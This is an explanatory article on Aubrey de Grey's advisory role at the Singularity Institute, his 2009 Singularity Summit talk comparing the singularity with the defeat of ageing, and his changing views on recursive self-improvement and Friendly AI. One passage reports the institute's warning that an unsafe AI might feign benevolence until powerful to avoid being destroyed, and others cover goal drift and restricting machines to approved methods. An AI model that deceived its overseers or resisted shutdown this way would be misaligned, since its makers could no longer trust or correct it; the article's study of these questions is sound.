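# Aubrey de Grey, the Singularity Institute and the Singularity Summits

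## De Grey's role at the Singularity Institute and what the records show

Aubrey de Grey is a British biomedical gerontologist who looks for medical treatments for ageing. Before he turned to biology, he worked in computing, including artificial intelligence (AI). From late 2004, and apparently until at least 2011, he sat on the advisory board of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small American non-profit that studied how to make smarter-than-human machines safe. He spoke at the institute's yearly public conference, the Singularity Summit, in New York in October 2009.

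De Grey took a degree in computer science at Cambridge in 1985 and a doctorate in biology there in 2000, according to *Team & Advisors*, the staff page of LEV Foundation, the longevity charity where he is president. Coursalytics' *Aubrey De Grey*, a copy of his biography from Singularity University, adds six years of private-sector research in software verification, which means checking that programs do what they are supposed to do. De Grey himself calls his earlier field artificial intelligence. In *Dr. Aubrey de Grey*, he told the biotechnology executive Yuri Deigin that he changed subject after discovering in the early 1990s that hardly any biologists were working on ageing, and that he switched fully in about 1995. It is hard to tell from these accounts how much of his earlier work was AI in the sense that interested the institute.

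In the summer of 2000, after five years of reading and conferences, de Grey arrived at the idea behind Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence (SENS), a programme for repairing the bodily damage that makes up ageing. He compares it with the upkeep of a vintage car, which can run for a century if a mechanic keeps fixing what wears out. He sorts the damage into seven categories and proposes a type of repair for each. For example, doctors would add stem cells where the body does not replace dead cells, and supply enzymes to break down waste that builds up inside cells.

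### The institute and its Summits

The same summer, on 22 July 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, and Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, founded the Singularity Institute in Atlanta. They had met on the Extropy chat list, an online forum for transhumanists, who want to use technology to extend human abilities and lifespans. These details come from *Yudkowsky* (2005), a blogger's November 2005 copy of an early version of Wikipedia's article on the institute.

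The Singularity Institute was very small when de Grey came into contact with it. In May 2004 its executive director, Tyler Emerson (2004), sought $10,000 in matching donations in *The SIAI Voice* to help pay Yudkowsky a subsistence salary. In the same bulletin, he announced that the institute planned to build the world's first artificial general intelligence, a machine able to think across all subjects as people do, but would not start until it had proof that the result would be good for humanity. The institute moved to Silicon Valley in early 2005 and took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013. MIRI now argues that further AI development will by default end in human extinction, and it advocates an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human machines.

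The Singularity Summit ran from 2006 to 2012. MIRI's *Singularity Summit* credits the institute, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel with founding it. In a correction to *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, a post on the life-extension blog Fight Aging!, however, Emerson wrote at the time that the first Summit was a Stanford University event that the institute only co-sponsored. By 2007 the institute was organising the conference itself. It told supporters in its *December 2012 Newsletter* that Singularity University had acquired the Summit.

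### What the terms mean

People in this circle used the word "singularity" in more than one sense. Emerson's bulletin defined it as the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence. De Grey described it as a "phase change" in the rate of progress, after which nobody can foresee even the general character of what comes next (*Aubrey talk on Longevity and the Singularity transcribed*, Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, 2007). The writer Vernor Vinge had taken the word from physics, where it refers to the centre of a black hole, where the known laws no longer apply.

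Recursive self-improvement connects the two senses. A system that understands its own workings well enough to improve them also gets better at making improvements, so each gain helps produce the next. A hard takeoff is a very fast version of this process, in which a system goes from roughly human-level ability to superintelligence, meaning a mind far more capable than any human in nearly every kind of thinking. Yudkowsky's answer to the danger was Friendly AI, the institute's name for a self-improving machine whose goals reliably stay good for humans while it rewrites itself.

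De Grey brought two terms of his own from the study of ageing. Longevity escape velocity is the rate at which anti-ageing therapies must improve for their users to stay ahead of age-related decline. For example, if a treatment gives 60-year-olds thirty more healthy years, researchers have three decades to produce a better one. Patients can keep avoiding decline if each improvement arrives before the benefit of the last runs out. The Methuselarity is the moment when therapies first improve at that rate. In *Living to 1000*, an interview with the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, de Grey explained that he expects only one such moment because he is fairly sure that progress will not drop below the required rate again.

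### The advisory role

The best evidence for when de Grey became an advisor is second-hand. The institute announced its advisory board on 14 October 2004 with two members: Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, and Christine Peterson of the Foresight Nanotech Institute, a nanotechnology group. De Grey and Kurzweil joined "later that year", according to the Wikipedia text in *Yudkowsky*, which puts de Grey's appointment between mid-October and the end of December 2004. No announcement of it by the institute has been found.

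The date is probably at least roughly right, because someone wrote the Wikipedia passage within about a year of the event. The same article and the institute's bulletin also give the same day in April 2004 for Michael Anissimov's appointment as advocacy director, and their dates for Emerson's appointment are a week apart. The bulletin is also consistent with de Grey taking his role later. In May 2004 Emerson mentioned him there only as a speaker at TransVision, a transhumanist conference that the institute was sponsoring, and introduced him as a co-founder of the Methuselah Mouse Prize. De Grey and the institute were therefore both involved in the conference some months before he took the role.

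Firmer evidence begins in 2007, when the institute published an interview that introduced de Grey as "an SIAI Advisor". Fight Aging!'s *SIAI Interview With Aubrey de Grey* quotes the introduction, and the web address of the institute's post carries the date 18 June 2007. In the IEET transcript, de Grey also said that he worked "as an advisor to the Singularity Institute". The institute's newsletter, *February 2008 Update* (Emerson, 2008), listed him under "Leadership News" alongside Kurzweil, Thiel, Yudkowsky and the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Steve Omohundro. That section covered both staff and advisors and gave de Grey no title. Its two items about him, neither related to AI, were a conference on ageing that he was to host in Los Angeles that June and an appearance on the television comedy show *The Colbert Report*.

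The start of de Grey's advisory role can be dated approximately, but its end is unknown. No resignation notice, closing announcement or dated final list of advisors has turned up. Wikipedia's *Singularity Institute* (2011), which another blogger copied in April of that year, still had him on the advisory board with Bostrom, Thiel and Peterson. By then Kurzweil was one of the institute's directors. That version of the article carried a warning, dated July 2010, that it needed more citations, and perhaps nobody had recently checked the list of advisors. In the 80,000 Hours interview, the questioner called de Grey "an adviser to the group", and he did not correct this. The interview is undated, but it probably took place before the institute changed its name in January 2013, because the questioner used the old initials.

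In the IEET transcript, de Grey explained why he took the role. He thought technologies that aim to transform the human condition have a lot in common, psychologically and philosophically as well as technically, and this gave him a link with AI. He had also worked in AI research twenty years earlier. And he spent much of his time on how society would respond to the defeat of ageing. He argued that the upheaval from one profound advance tends to overlap with that from another, so people planning for either can learn from each other.

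He said he could help the institute in three ways. He could offer technical help from his years in AI, though he said he was no longer a cutting-edge researcher there and did not feel qualified to judge forecasts of when the singularity would come. He could also advise on publicity. He called himself a high-profile scientist who did a lot of media work, and he thought the institute needed advice from people like him on "how to get good exposure". Finally, he could help it understand how the sciences affect one another. For example, very intelligent machines might speed up the development of medicine that extends life.

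Of these, only publicity has some support in the documents, since the institute told its readers about his television appearance. There is no record in them of pay, board meetings or any specific advice he gave. Small non-profits often have advisory boards partly to associate themselves with well-known names, and nothing in the documents rules that out here. De Grey himself described a working relationship, with "an awful lot of different dimensions" through which he could be useful.

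### His place in the Summit programmes

Although de Grey was an advisor to the institute, he was not a regular speaker at its conference. MIRI lists the talks for all seven years, and an index on the discussion site LessWrong, *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links*, covers 2006 to 2011. Both include him only for 2009.

| Year | Date and place | De Grey on the programme |
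|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 13 May, Stanford University | No |
| 2007 | 8–9 September, Palace of Fine Arts, San Francisco | No |
| 2008 | 25 October, Montgomery Theater, San Jose | No |
| 2009 | October, 92nd Street Y, New York | One talk and one panel |
| 2010 | 14–15 August, Hyatt Regency, San Francisco | No |
| 2011 | 15–16 October, New York | No |
| 2012 | 13–14 October, Nob Hill Masonic Center, San Francisco | No |

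De Grey's 2009 talk was titled "The Singularity and the Methuselarity: similarities and differences". He appeared with Thiel and Yudkowsky on the panel, "Changing the world". The New Atlantis, which had a reporter in the audience, described the panel as the second-to-last item of the Summit, with the institute's Michael Vassar as moderator.

These lists are not perfect. Wikipedia counts the venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson among the twelve speakers of 2006, but neither index has a talk by him that year. Wikipedia's list also omits de Grey, however. Separate evidence for 2007 comes from the institute's own press release, *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA* (Emerson, 2007), which lists seventeen confirmed speakers but not de Grey.

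The later summits still covered his subject, but other people gave the talks. In 2010 Goertzel spoke on "AI against aging" and the biologist Ellen Heber-Katz on a mouse that regenerates tissue, and the 2011 programme had talks on longevity and regenerative medicine. Separate conferences under the Singularity Summit name also took place in Melbourne in 2010, 2011 and 2012. They had their own programmes, and an appearance at one would not count towards the total for the institute's series.

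### Where the transcript comes from

IEET presents its transcript as a talk from the 2006 Summit, which is hard to reconcile with the gap in that year's programme. The transcript's origin matters because it is the fullest statement of why de Grey advised the institute and what he thought of its work. IEET posted it on 8 September 2007, the opening day of the second Summit, under the title "Longevity Escape Velocity and the Singularity", and credited the transcription to the People Database Project. No list of the 2006 talks includes one with that title.

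The text more likely comes from the interview the institute published in June 2007. By that September, the institute's website had seven interviews about AI in a similar format, each available as a video and a transcript. In the introduction that Fight Aging! quotes, the institute said that de Grey discusses his role there, how the work of his own Methuselah Foundation relates to the institute's, the possible "negative side of the singularity", and the reasoning behind Friendly AI research. The transcript covers all four topics, and in it de Grey himself speaks of the singularity's "negative side".

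The text also reads like an interview with the questions edited out. De Grey begins by giving his name and profession, as people do for a camera, and never greets an audience or mentions the Summit. He discusses Kurzweil's forecasts but does not refer to any talk by Kurzweil at the event, although Kurzweil gave the keynote in 2006. He moves from subject to subject with little connection, and late in the text he introduces himself as a biologist again.

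The institute certainly recorded interviews like this away from the Summit stage. IEET's *Jamais Argues for an Open Source Singularity* (2007) reports that an institute team interviewed the futurist Jamais Cascio the night before the 2007 Summit, where he also gave a talk. A team may have filmed de Grey in the same way around the time of the 2006 Summit, which would explain IEET's label as a natural mistake and make the recording a year older than its publication, but this is only a guess. The identification with the June 2007 interview is also an inference, though a strong one, and only the institute's original post or the video could confirm it. Until one of them is found, the safest description of the text is a recorded statement by de Grey as an advisor, from 2007 or somewhat earlier.

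## What he said as an advisor about self-improving machines

In the statement that IEET published in 2007, de Grey said the Singularity Institute was important mainly as a defence against other people "inventing careless AI that wipes us all out". His argument runs as follows:

1. Researchers will probably reach smarter-than-human intelligence through recursive self-improvement, which brings a hard takeoff.
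2. The resulting machines may not value humans.
3. Someone should therefore build Friendly AI before anyone else builds the unfriendly kind by accident.
4. Nobody knows whether Friendly AI is possible, but it is worth trying.

He gave some of these steps as other people's opinion and some as his own.

### Why the takeoff would be fast

De Grey distinguished two common meanings of "singularity", smarter-than-human intelligence and a sudden change in the rate of progress, and thought it "a bit of a coincidence" that they should go together. Nobody knew how to build a smarter-than-human mind, he said, and people who had studied the question had concluded that only a recursively self-improving system would reach that level. Such a system would improve far faster than any earlier technology, so it would also bring the sudden change in progress. If researchers found a slower route to superintelligence,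 the two would no longer coincide, and the matter would be much less urgent.

At the 2007 Summit, Yudkowsky similarly divided the ideas into three schools of thought, according to Bailey (2007) in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* One holds that nobody can see past the arrival of superintelligence, and another that information technology is accelerating exponentially. The third expects an "intelligence explosion" once intelligence starts improving itself. De Grey's argument for the institute depends mostly on this third idea.

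De Grey introduced "hard takeoff" as other people's term, then endorsed the idea. He said it was "reasonable to suppose" that self-improving computers would achieve the singularity "in next to no time", but gave no reason for the speed. The institute offered some reasons in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, who described two opposing pressures. Each improvement makes an AI better at AI research, but the easiest improvements come first, so later ones may be harder to find. They expected the first pressure to win, partly because they thought software was the bottleneck. By the time someone wrote the right program, there might be enough spare hardware to run many fast copies of it. They also admitted that the rate was hard to estimate and said only that an explosion "may be sudden", so they sounded less sure of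 the speed than de Grey did.

### Why the machines might be dangerous, and what friendliness means

De Grey said that self-improving machines "may not like us terribly much" or may decide that humans are unimportant. He added that this might not be so bad from an objective observer's point of view, "but we are not objective".

Yudkowsky and colleagues would have objected to the word "like". They dismissed the resentful robot as science fiction and argued that indifference was the more likely danger. A machine could take the scarce resources humans need to survive, such as all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy, and use them for some goal of its own. They also warned that an unsafe AI might imitate benevolence until it became powerful, since its makers would otherwise destroy it. De Grey left this out, although it makes the problem much harder, because good behaviour in tests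 does not prove that a machine is friendly if it can pretend.

He attributed the idea of a race to the institute, which "takes the view that we've got to get there first", but he also accepted it. He said the institute was important for the reason its own people gave. Many computer scientists thought the danger too distant to worry about, but he sided with the "very smart people" who were not so sure. He compared the problem with one in his own field. He expected "pandemonium" once people came to believe that medicine would defeat ageing. He thought this might happen within ten years, well before the therapies existed, and he wanted society to plan for it early.

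By 2010 the institute put less weight on being the first to build Friendly AI. Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that it was too small to do all the research and hoped to get others started. They doubted that a treaty restricting AI could work, because AI's benefits and competitive advantages would make it hard to enforce. But they also warned of an arms race in which the winner might be whoever was most willing to trade safety for speed. This is a serious problem for the argument as de Grey gave it, because a group that hurries to build Friendly AI first may push its rivals to hurry as well.

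De Grey was most doubtful about friendliness. He did not know whether a machine could be free to improve itself without also being free to become unfriendly. The institute answered that a machine would normally want to keep its goals. In the 2010 paper's example, Gandhi would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to kill people, and an AI with good goals should likewise refuse to give itself bad ones. This is a reason for hope but leaves de Grey's question open, because the AI would have to predict correctly what each change to its code will do, and in the paper's scenario it might need to make a million changes without a catastrophic mistake.

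He also doubted that anyone could define "friendly" in terms a computer can use. He thought the correct definition was ultimately the outcome, which is that the machine does not kill everybody and defends people against things that might. The difficulty was turning this intuitive idea into an algorithm, and he said much of the institute's work was therefore philosophy rather than computing.

Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the institute thought nobody could guarantee outcomes, but that programmers might be able to guarantee what a machine is trying to do. Someone inspecting Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, couldn't have told that it would beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, but might have seen that it was searching for winning positions. They also thought human values were too complicated to write down, and suggested that an AI might learn them by observing people and asking questions.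 Programmers then wouldn't need a complete list of values, but they would still have to specify what counts as learning them correctly, which is a version of the problem de Grey raised.

### His reservations about the singularity

De Grey could support the institute without wanting a singularity because he saw its work as defensive. When asked, in effect, whether the singularity would be a good thing, he said he was not sure. He thought progress might be "too fast", and that a manageable rate, which people could achieve with the brains they evolved to have, might be "the best way to go". He thought a world without computers would have been acceptable, with progress still accelerating but more slowly. He cared about speed only because he wanted Friendly AI to be built before unfriendly AI.

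He declined to judge when the singularity might come, but in his own field he gave a 50% chance of reaching longevity escape velocity within 25 or 30 years if the research had good funding for the next ten. He said it could take 100 years with bad luck.

Within about two years he had become more willing to forecast AI too. In *The Unmasking of True Human Nature* (2009), his answer to the website Edge's yearly question for scientists and writers, he predicted that recursively self-improving AI, machines that assemble things atom by atom, and the defeat of ageing would "probably all arrive within the next few decades". He thought it unlikely that any of them would wipe out humanity, and expected superintelligent computers to protect people from asteroids and even nearby supernovae. According to Fight Aging!'s *Interview With Aubrey de Grey at h+ Magazine* (2009), he also told the transhumanist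 magazine h+ that he "strongly" supported research towards full-blown AI because much smarter machines might solve the harder problems of ageing. These views do not strictly contradict his earlier statement, in which he had already said that intelligent machines might speed up medicine. But neither piece includes his earlier worry about progress being too fast.

### Kurzweil's forecasts and the cost of AI

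Kurzweil told the 2007 Summit by video link that AI would exist before 2030, as Bailey reported. De Grey thought forecasts like this relied "to a profound extent" on lasting public enthusiasm, because trends such as Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, can end when people stop caring. He said aviation had advanced from the Wright brothers to supersonic airliners, then stalled before anyone built the expected flying cars. He also said nobody reached Mars in the 1980s because the national pride behind the Moon landings had gone.

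He expected the test to come when laboratory results made people take AI or life extension seriously. Enthusiasm might then snowball, as it had with the internet, or people might decide, possibly too late, that the idea was bad. He mentioned nuclear weapons in connection with the second possibility.

His examples of flying cars and Mars missions count against a general law of accelerating progress, but they are weaker against Kurzweil because they do not show that progress in computing will stall. At the same Summit, Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, pointed out that neither world economic growth nor life expectancy was accelerating. Kurzweil replied that his projections were generally about information technology.

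Later in the IEET transcript, de Grey said that developing AI is basically a matter of developing algorithms, which "goes on in people's heads" and needs only fairly cheap hardware. He therefore thought AI might well advance without the kind of public effort that went into the Moon landings, nuclear weapons or the human genome. This is hard to reconcile with his doubts about Kurzweil, because public enthusiasm hardly matters if a few programmers can cheaply build a self-improving machine that then achieves the singularity almost immediately.

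The two claims can be reconciled only by narrowing one of them. Public enthusiasm may control progress in expensive technologies, and therefore the broad advance on many fronts that de Grey took Kurzweil to be predicting, but not the first breakthrough in AI. De Grey's 2009 essay contains a better reason to doubt Kurzweil's dates. In it, he called fundamental breakthroughs unpredictable and the refinements that follow them "remarkably predictable". If self-improving AI still needs a fundamental breakthrough, nobody can reliably predict when it will arrive, however enthusiastic the public is. The argument for the institute also depends on AI being cheap to develop, because a careless group is much more likely to build a dangerous machine by accident if it can do so without a national programme.

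### How his claims compare with AI in 2026

AI did not stay cheap to develop. Goldman Sachs estimated that construction jobs tied to data centres were 319,000 above trend, as Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Google DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory, credited one Gemini 4 model's unusually strong result partly to more computing power, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). De Grey was right that AI could advance without a government project on the scale of the Moon landings, but private companies have had to spend heavily instead. His point about enthusiasm therefore applies to AI more than he allowed, although the enthusiasm that mattered came largely from investors and customers. A small group is also now less likely than he feared to build a leading system by accident.

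The evidence on the hard takeoff is mixed. In the October report, Google DeepMind found no significant acceleration in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal measure of AI capability had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Faridi (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement* that a month later the laboratory's chief said recursive self-improvement was a significant factor in its recent gains and faster releases.

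These statements are compatible if AI is helping to build its successors while each further gain becomes harder to find, the diminishing returns the institute described in 2010. Kavukcuoglu was using the term more loosely than de Grey, who meant a system that improves itself automatically. Google DeepMind's experience shows that AI can take over a large part of its own development without an immediate explosion, a middle stage that de Grey did not discuss. It does not refute his prediction about a fully automatic system, because the company's engineers still direct most of the work.

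### The 2015 essay on "minions"

By 2015 de Grey doubted that recursive self-improvement could happen at all. In *When Is A Minion Not A Minion?* (2015), his answer to Edge's question about machines that think, he argued for a more modest goal. He ranked work, meaning time spent on unfulfilling tasks, as humanity's second most severe problem. He thought the purpose of AI was to hand this work to "minions", robots with enough common sense to do it under minimal supervision.

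He distinguished two ways a machine might improve. In iterative improvement, it adds to the list of things it can do. In recursive improvement, it also changes its algorithms for deciding what to do. He repeated the concern that a recursive process might run out of control and that the machine's goals might drift, and he wrote that work on a reliably friendly system had made "precious little progress". But he rejected the goal because he "quite strongly" suspected that recursive self-improvement was mathematically impossible, not for these other reasons.

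De Grey argued by analogy with the halting problem, the proven result that no general method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. He suspected that, by some undiscovered measure of complexity, no program can write a better program than itself. A program could still learn from the outside world, but he thought this would produce only the less frightening, iterative kind of improvement, which would end once machines were as smart as humanity and had nothing new to learn. He admitted that the argument was not "anywhere near iron-clad" and regretted that, as far as he knew, nobody was really working on the question.

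There are good reasons to doubt it. The halting problem rules out a method that works for every program, but a machine can improve itself by finding just some changes that work. A short program can also generate and test millions of others, and one of those may perform better than the original even if it is simpler by some measure. Yudkowsky and colleagues had already pointed to Gödel machines, theoretical programs that make provably optimal improvements to themselves under certain assumptions. De Grey did not say which of those assumptions would fail. It is also unclear why machines would run out of things to learn when they matched humans, since they could do new experiments. Earlier in the same essay, de Grey had imagined machines that discover how to do things nobody can yet do.

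He was more worried about rights. People already disagree about what they owe to animals, and he thought it might be impossible even in principle to make objective moral judgements about machines, which would differ from humans far more than animals do. For example, societies can compromise on the right to reproduce when resources are limited, but he did not see how such compromises could work for a "species" able to copy itself almost without limit.

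Minions were meant to avoid both problems. De Grey defined common sense as the ability to find a nearly optimal way of reaching a goal from incomplete information, choosing only among methods that people have approved in advance. A minion would not look for new methods. It would not build a copy of itself unless copying was on its list of approved methods, even if it "knew" that many machines could finish a job faster than one. De Grey claimed that such a list could rule out recursive self-improvement entirely.

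This would limit what a machine could do, but it leaves much of the difficulty to the people writing the list. A robot that works with little supervision will meet situations they did not foresee, and a short list would often leave it unable to act. A long list might permit actions that do harm in combination. De Grey also saw that the list would not restrain anyone who preferred a more creative machine. He expected people to eventually develop any possible technology that anyone found desirable. He therefore proposed working out the rights of thinking machines now and testing the conclusions on machines only slightly aware of their goals. He predicted that these attempts at ethics would fail, and hoped that the failure might persuade researchers to stop.

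His view of self-improvement had changed the most since 2007. Back then he found a rapid takeoff reasonable and expected self-improving machines within decades, but now he suspected that such machines were impossible. He had also stopped presenting Friendly AI as the thing to build and now preferred machines that could not rewrite themselves. His interest in machines as minions, however, predated his work for the institute. He told the podcaster Tim Doyle, in *The Scientist Who Plans To End Aging Forever*, that he had gone into AI as a young man to solve "the problem of work" through automation.

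### More recent remarks

No dated remarks by de Grey on the dangers of AI from 2025 or 2026 have turned up. The closest is an undated interview with the podcaster Peter McCormack, which includes less than three minutes on AlphaFold (Google DeepMind's protein-structure program), artificial general intelligence and AI risk. According to the programme notes, he thinks AI in medicine cannot replace missing biological experiments. In another undated podcast, Extrapolate's *How We End Aging in 15 Years*, he similarly argued that even simulations of single cells can mislead without new physical data.

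This is a more limited role for AI than the one he described to h+ in 2009, and it also sets his view apart from Kurzweil's. Kurzweil now expects AI and biology to bring longevity escape velocity by 2032, according to Gefen (2026) in *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’*. De Grey told McCormack that the chance of reaching it within 12 to 15 years was about even.

David Wood, the part-time executive director of de Grey's LEV Foundation, argued in *Removing the pressure to rush* (2026) that fear of dying from ageing makes people more willing to accept the risks of superintelligence, because they hope it will find a cure in time. He proposed funding the foundation's experiments on middle-aged mice, reasoning that if existing AI and laboratory work could extend the animals' lives substantially, people would have less reason to rush. He called this a hypothesis, offered no data on how many AI developers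 think this way, and ended with an appeal for donations to the foundation. He did not attribute the argument to de Grey.

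## The 2009 Summit talk comparing the singularity with the defeat of ageing

De Grey spoke at the Summit on the afternoon of Sunday 4 October 2009, in a 25-minute slot just before Yudkowsky's. In a July press release, the Singularity Institute (2009) had announced that he would discuss the ethics of extending human life, but by the end of September his talk was titled "The Singularity and the Methuselarity: Similarities and Differences".

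De Grey used the same title for an essay, *The Singularity and the Methuselarity* (2009), which Renata Bushko published in a collection on the future of health. Later in 2009 he repeated the talk at the Humanity+ Summit, a transhumanist conference, and told the audience he had first given it at the Singularity Summit. Bryan Bishop typed a transcript while de Grey spoke, according to Fight Aging!'s *Transcripts From the 2009 Humanity+ Summit* (2009), so the transcript's wording is probably close but not exact.

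De Grey gave different origins for the word "Methuselarity" in the essay and the talk. In the essay's abstract, he wrote of a threshold "which I here christen" the Methuselarity. In the talk, he said that the name came from a friend, Paul Hynek, a couple of years earlier. Fight Aging! also quotes him telling the magazine h+ in 2009 that "someone recently" had suggested it. The credit to Hynek is more believable, because de Grey had little reason to credit someone else with a word he had invented. "Christen" may only mean that he was putting the name into print. He coined the older term, longevity escape velocity, himself in 2004, according to The New Yorker's *How to Live Forever and Get Rich Doing It* (2025).

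### How therapies could stay ahead of ageing

De Grey began by saying that metabolism, the chemistry that keeps the body alive, produces damage as a side effect, and that this damage eventually causes disease. He thought that doctors who treat the diseases of old age step in too late, since the damage causing them keeps accumulating. Other researchers hoped to slow the damage by adjusting metabolism, but he said that nobody understood metabolism well enough to do this without doing more harm than good. He proposed instead to leave metabolism alone and periodically remove the damage before it made people ill.

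De Grey expected the first good therapies to add about 30 years. Repeating them would add little more, because the kinds of damage they missed would keep building up. But patients would not need a second treatment for 15 or 20 years, and by then researchers would have learned to repair some of those kinds too. A patient could therefore be biologically younger after the second treatment than after the first.

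For this reason he did not think medicine had to control ageing completely. In *Bootstrapping Our Way to an Ageless Future* (2007), he wrote that full control would probably take centuries, but that something equivalent in practice could arrive within a few decades.

De Grey also argued that the necessary rate of improvement falls over time. As an illustration, suppose that hard-to-repair damage builds up at one unit a year, spread equally across many types, and that a patient is treated at ages 80, 100 and 120. The first treatment can repair half of the types. Researchers then learn to repair a third of the remaining types by the second treatment, and a quarter of those still left by the third. De Grey used these fractions in the talk. Each treatment clears all the damage of every type that doctors can repair by then.

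| Age at treatment | Damage just before | Share of types still beyond repair | Damage left afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 units | One half | 40 units |
| 100 | 60 units | One third | 33.3 units |
| 120 | 53.3 units | One quarter | 30 units |

At 100, for example, a third of the types are still beyond repair and, after building up for 100 years, account for 33.3 units. The patient's damage falls after each visit even though the advances get smaller. The first covers half of all types, the second another sixth and the third another twelfth. If research then stopped and the patient repeated the third treatment every 20 years, the damage would not return to 80 units until the patient was 260.

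The patient must first survive 80 units, however. Someone whose body fails at 75 dies before the first treatment. De Grey applied this to himself in an interview with Big Think, recorded two days before his talk. He was 46, and said that he would probably live to 90 or 95 if the therapies came too late for him, but could live indefinitely if they came in time. He thought there was at least a 10% chance that the therapies would take a century.

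This sharp divide also explains a remark he made in New York. According to a live report quoted in Fight Aging!'s *Coverage of This Year's Singularity Summit* (2009), he predicted that the first person to live to 1,000 would be only about twenty years "older" than the first to reach 150. "Older" must be a slip, because anyone born earlier who lived to 1,000 would also have reached 150 first. *Longevity escape velocity*, a copy of Wikipedia's article, quotes another version in which the first thousand-year-old is about ten years younger. His point was that people born only slightly later than the first person to reach 150 might have therapies good enough to keep them alive for centuries.

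The mechanism is arithmetically sound, but it depends on two uncertain biological assumptions: that researchers can keep finding repairs for the remaining types of damage, and that no serious new types appear at ages nobody has yet reached. De Grey's evidence for the second was a 100-year-old car that needed no more maintenance than it had 20 or 30 years before. But mechanics have a complete design for a car and can replace any part, which doctors cannot do with a brain. Researchers would also need to know that a therapy was safe over decades, but they would have only the 20 years between treatments to develop and test the next one.

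De Grey complained to h+ that people found escape velocity more ridiculous than 30 extra years, although he considered it "far LESS speculative". This can be true only of the step from the 30 years to escape velocity. Patients need the 30 years first on his route, so reaching escape velocity that way cannot be more likely than gaining the 30 years.

### Why the two kinds of progress differ

The Methuselarity allows progress to slow down, but the singularity in de Grey's essay requires it to speed up. In ordinary exponential growth, each doubling takes the same amount of time. De Grey suggested that each improvement in a self-improving computer might take half as long as the one before. If the first doubling of its ability took two years, the next one year, the next six months, and so on, all the doublings would fit within four years, and its ability would in theory become infinite by the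 end of that time.

De Grey wrote that he could see "no argument" why a computer should not improve in this way, but he needed a reason to think that it would. Besides calculation, designing better computers requires building new hardware and running experiments, which do not automatically speed up when the designer thinks faster. If each round of improvement needed at least three months of manufacturing and testing, no doubling could take less than three months. Progress might still be extremely fast, but it would not become infinite in four years.

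He also doubted whether such a machine was possible. In the h+ interview, as quoted in Futurismic's *Aubrey de Grey on the Singularity*, he said that it was easy to write a program that changes a small part of itself, but that it might be "mathematically impossible" to write one that changes enough of itself to bring about an unforeseeable future. He thought that without such machines, people would remain part of the process and drastically limit its speed. The doubt he developed in his 2015 essay on minions therefore dates back to at least 2009. The halving times in his own essay are best read as what might follow if fully self-improving machines were possible.

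De Grey had a milder reservation about Kurzweil's version of the singularity, in which technology as a whole accelerates exponentially. He called the general idea "pretty much unassailable" but pointed out that individual technologies eventually level off and that engineers must then find a new approach. The long-term rate of progress therefore differs from the short-term rate by an amount that depends on how often they need a new approach. Forecasts that extend a recent trend can get the dates badly wrong even if progress continues.

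### Would the end of ageing change life more?

De Grey's most disputed claim was that the Methuselarity would change human life more than a singularity that people survived. He accepted that the singularity would be more dramatic in what machines could do. But he thought computers would be "really hardly computers at all in terms of how we use them" even before they reached human-level intelligence. If the machines were friendly, people would notice them less as they became easier to use, and might hardly notice when they passed the human level. Life expectancy, though, would go from rising gradually to having no fixed limit "just like that".

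The audience does not seem to have been very interested. The science writer Razib Khan, who attended, wrote in *Singularity Summit 2009* (Khan 2009) that de Grey was "trying to provoke" but that few people "bit". Ross included an edited version of the journalist Ronald Bailey's review in another page, also called *Singularity Summit 2009*. That version has one sentence on de Grey, which covers the idea that medicine could advance faster than people age but not the comparison with the singularity.

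The Independent's *Is the human life span accelerating faster than people age?* brought a simpler version of the claim to a wider public, reporting de Grey's view that escape velocity would be "more important than the Singularity" and would make people "essentially" immortal. In the Big Think interview, de Grey had objected to the word "immortality" because he worked on preventing sickness and could not stop people from being hit by trucks.

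There is a good case for the half of the claim about ageing. De Grey estimated that ageing killed 100,000 people a day. He also expected its defeat to change how people planned their lives. Women could put off having children because there would be no menopause. People with centuries ahead of them might refuse dangerous work, so armies would find it harder to recruit, and societies would spend more on vaccines and safer cars.

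However, these changes might not come "just like that". In the worked example, the patient leaves the first treatment without knowing whether researchers will have a better one ready in 20 years. Nobody would notice the Methuselarity on the day it happened. People would change their plans when they came to believe in it, which de Grey expected to happen before the therapies existed.

The part of de Grey's claim about computers is weaker. A technology can fade into the background and still transform daily life, as electricity did. He was right that computers would become easier to use, since people now instruct AI systems in ordinary language. But the effects on work are easy to notice. AI now writes most of Google DeepMind's production code, for example, so directing and checking its work has become a large part of an engineer's job there. Because DeepMind is a leading AI laboratory, the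 change affects research as well as routine programming.

The wider economy has changed less. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to the December 2026 Fortune article on its analysis. That is few compared with a US workforce of more than 150 million, and the same article reported that only a quarter of US businesses were using AI. But machines are not just part of the background for people who lose their jobs to them. The evidence so far counts against de Grey's premise that easy-to-use machines would have little effect on people's lives, though it cannot settle whether superintelligence would change them more than the end of ageing would.

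De Grey's other statements also make it hard to accept the premise that life after the singularity would feel much the same. In his 2015 essay, he wanted AI to take over the work that people find unfulfilling, which would change how most adults spend their days. In the IEET transcript, he had described the singularity as a point after which nobody could foresee even the general character of events. If that is true, he could not have known how life after it would feel.

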